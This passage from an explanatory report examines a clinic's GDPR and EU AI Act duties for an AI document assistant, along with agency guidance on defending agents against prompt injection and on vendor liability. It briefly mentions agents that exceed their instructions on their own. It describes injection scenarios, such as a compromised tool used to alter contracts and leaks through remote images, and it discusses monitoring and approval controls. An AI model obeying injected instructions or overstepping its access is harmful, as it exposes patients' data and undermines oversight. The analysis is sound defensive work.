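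Most document assistants are probably not high-risk systems under the Act. That category covers certain stand-alone uses, such as triaging emergency patients, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices that need outside certification. Software sold to diagnose patients from their blood results could fall into the second group, but a general assistant that summarises a PDF probably falls into neither.

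Even for high-risk systems, the duty has not started. The EU had planned to apply the first of these rules in August 2026, but postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, as De Smedt (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus On AI*. The EU adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. De Smedt writes that the EU can also limit the Act's requirements where product law, such as the rules for medical devices, already contains equivalent ones. For now, the clinic's duty to secure its assistant comes mainly from the GDPR.

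### A risk that may never go away

It is unclear what counts as appropriate security against an attack that nobody knows how to prevent. David C wrote an NCSC post contrasting prompt injection with SQL injection, partly because he had noticed experienced web security specialists confusing the two. They are used to flaws that can be fixed completely, and he doubts that prompt injection ever will be.

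He therefore treats prompt injection as a residual risk, meaning it remains after every precaution, and warns organisations to be wary of products that claim to "stop" it. Designers should assume that an attacker could get direct access to every tool the model can call. He says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

His "may never" is a judgement about models and doesn't rule out strong protection elsewhere in a system. He points to CaMeL as an early example of such a design. By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when few database-backed websites had dealt with the problem, and defaults improved only after a decade of data leaks. That history gives little reason to expect quick progress on prompt injection. Even a perfect defence could take years to reach an ordinary clinic.

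The clinic should list prompt injection in its impact assessment as a remaining risk, along with the controls that limit the damage. Because a national agency has publicly warned about these attacks, the clinic could hardly tell the authority that one was unforeseeable.

### Which practices the agencies recommend

In May 2026, Australia's cyber agency (ASD's ACSC) and five partners from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out giving an agent laboratory results, which the GDPR places in a specially protected category. It also rules out much of what vendors sell agents for. Organisations can follow the advice more easily when using an assistant that summarises an uploaded file and can't contact anyone, because it is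 hardly an agent.

The guidance isn't binding, and none of the six agencies belongs to an EU country, but a data protection authority could still consult it when deciding what the state of the art was.

The agencies agree most clearly on least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. In one scenario from the joint guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to email, financial systems and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and alters contracts while the logs look normal. NIST, the US standards institute, adds in *Back to the Future* that agents should have their own identities and short-lived credentials instead of borrowing a user's login. The clinic's log would then show that the assistant had opened 40 files on the nurse's behalf, so nobody would suspect the nurse of reading them.

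The advice on outgoing data is less uniform. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend data loss prevention tuned to agents, and list network egress among the actions that may need human approval. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* reports that the AEPD favours lists of permitted tools and services, and filters on the data that pass between an agent's reasoning steps. It also mentions a "rule of 2", apparently the one Meta published in 2025, under which an unsupervised agent may have at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to make changes or communicate externally. The rule closely resembles Willison's lethal trifecta.

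A third document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is mainly for developers who train or test highly capable agents. (US agencies have had to call AI "super intelligence" since an executive order in September 2026.) The practices include strict network allow-lists enforced at a monitored gateway, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They deal with agents that exceed their instructions on their own. Their definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it would not cover the clinic's leak.

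Human approval is the main point of disagreement. The six agencies want a person to approve actions where a mistake could cause serious harm, and the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions those are. NIST warns that frequent requests cause consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" to keep the work moving. It compares this to an existing attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person accepts one.

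Claude Code's approval figures support NIST's concern. The clinic could satisfy both sides if its software blocked unlisted destinations automatically and required approval only for rare actions that a nurse can judge, such as sending a letter to a named patient.

All of these sources recommend monitoring, but they differ on how much to record. David C suggests that logs might include the model's full input and output. He also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries. The joint guidance also includes the agent's internal reasoning, though it notes that such logs become enormous and repetitive. Agents should not be able to alter the logs. The clinic would also find it hard to reconcile full logs of routine work with the GDPR, which requires it to keep no more personal data than it needs.

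The joint guidance also recommends filters for prompt injection, but David C warns against blocking known phrases because an attacker can reword them endlessly. His agency co-wrote the guidance, so the difference may be one of emphasis. The guidance also advises against relying on any single safeguard.

Much of the American advice is unfinished. NIST set out ten principles on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. They include minimal, revocable access and records that the agent can't alter. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. NIST also plans to adapt its catalogue of security controls to agents, but the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, had no draft for agents as of 20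 October.

### Who bears the loss

Vendors sometimes acknowledge a risk but leave users to manage it. Anthropic told Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions, and both Anthropic and Microsoft declined reports about their coding tools because developers had agreed to trust the project. Such a warning doesn't determine who pays when something goes wrong.

Article 82 of the GDPR lets patients claim compensation from the clinic or the vendor. The 2023 judgment on the Bulgarian hack confirmed that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, so patients may not have to wait until somebody misuses their results. If both companies are responsible, each is liable for the full amount, and a company that pays it can recover the other's share.

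The vendor is liable only if it violated the duties that the GDPR places on processors or departed from the clinic's lawful instructions. One of those duties is appropriate security under Article 32, and a sentence on a help page doesn't cancel it. If the results had leaked through a route the vendor had known about for months, like the upload route that Rehberger reported to Anthropic, the patients could argue that the vendor should have closed it. The vendor would reply that it had advised against connecting sensitive files and that the clinic had connected them anyway.

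What the clinic and the vendor owe each other depends mainly on their contract. Software vendors' standard terms commonly cap what they owe a business customer, and the cap may not cover the cost of investigating a breach and writing to every patient. A small clinic usually can't negotiate a higher cap.

A sensible rule would hold each party responsible for what it controls. The clinic chooses which folder to connect and who may use the assistant, so it should be responsible for connecting too much. Only the vendor can fix its sandbox or stop its chat window from loading remote images. Warning the clinic about those flaws shifts the loss to the clinic, which can prevent it only by giving up the product.

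The GDPR hardly protects the purchasing manager's contract prices, because they are mostly not personal data. If a supplier's price leaks, the supplier may sue the manager's company for breaking a confidentiality clause. The company might also lose legal protection for its own trade secrets, since EU law protects them only if the holder has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. Connecting the whole contract archive to an agent that reads email from strangers could count against the company.

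Regulators and courts have yet to test most of this. As of late 2026, no publicly reported fine or judgment appears to concern an assistant that leaked documents after a prompt injection. This is unsurprising, since most known cases are demonstrations without victims, and patients who don't know their results leaked have no reason to complain. Violations of Articles 28 and 32 to 35 of the GDPR can bring fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But a clinic can't yet look up whether an authority would treat leaving live web access on as a violation.
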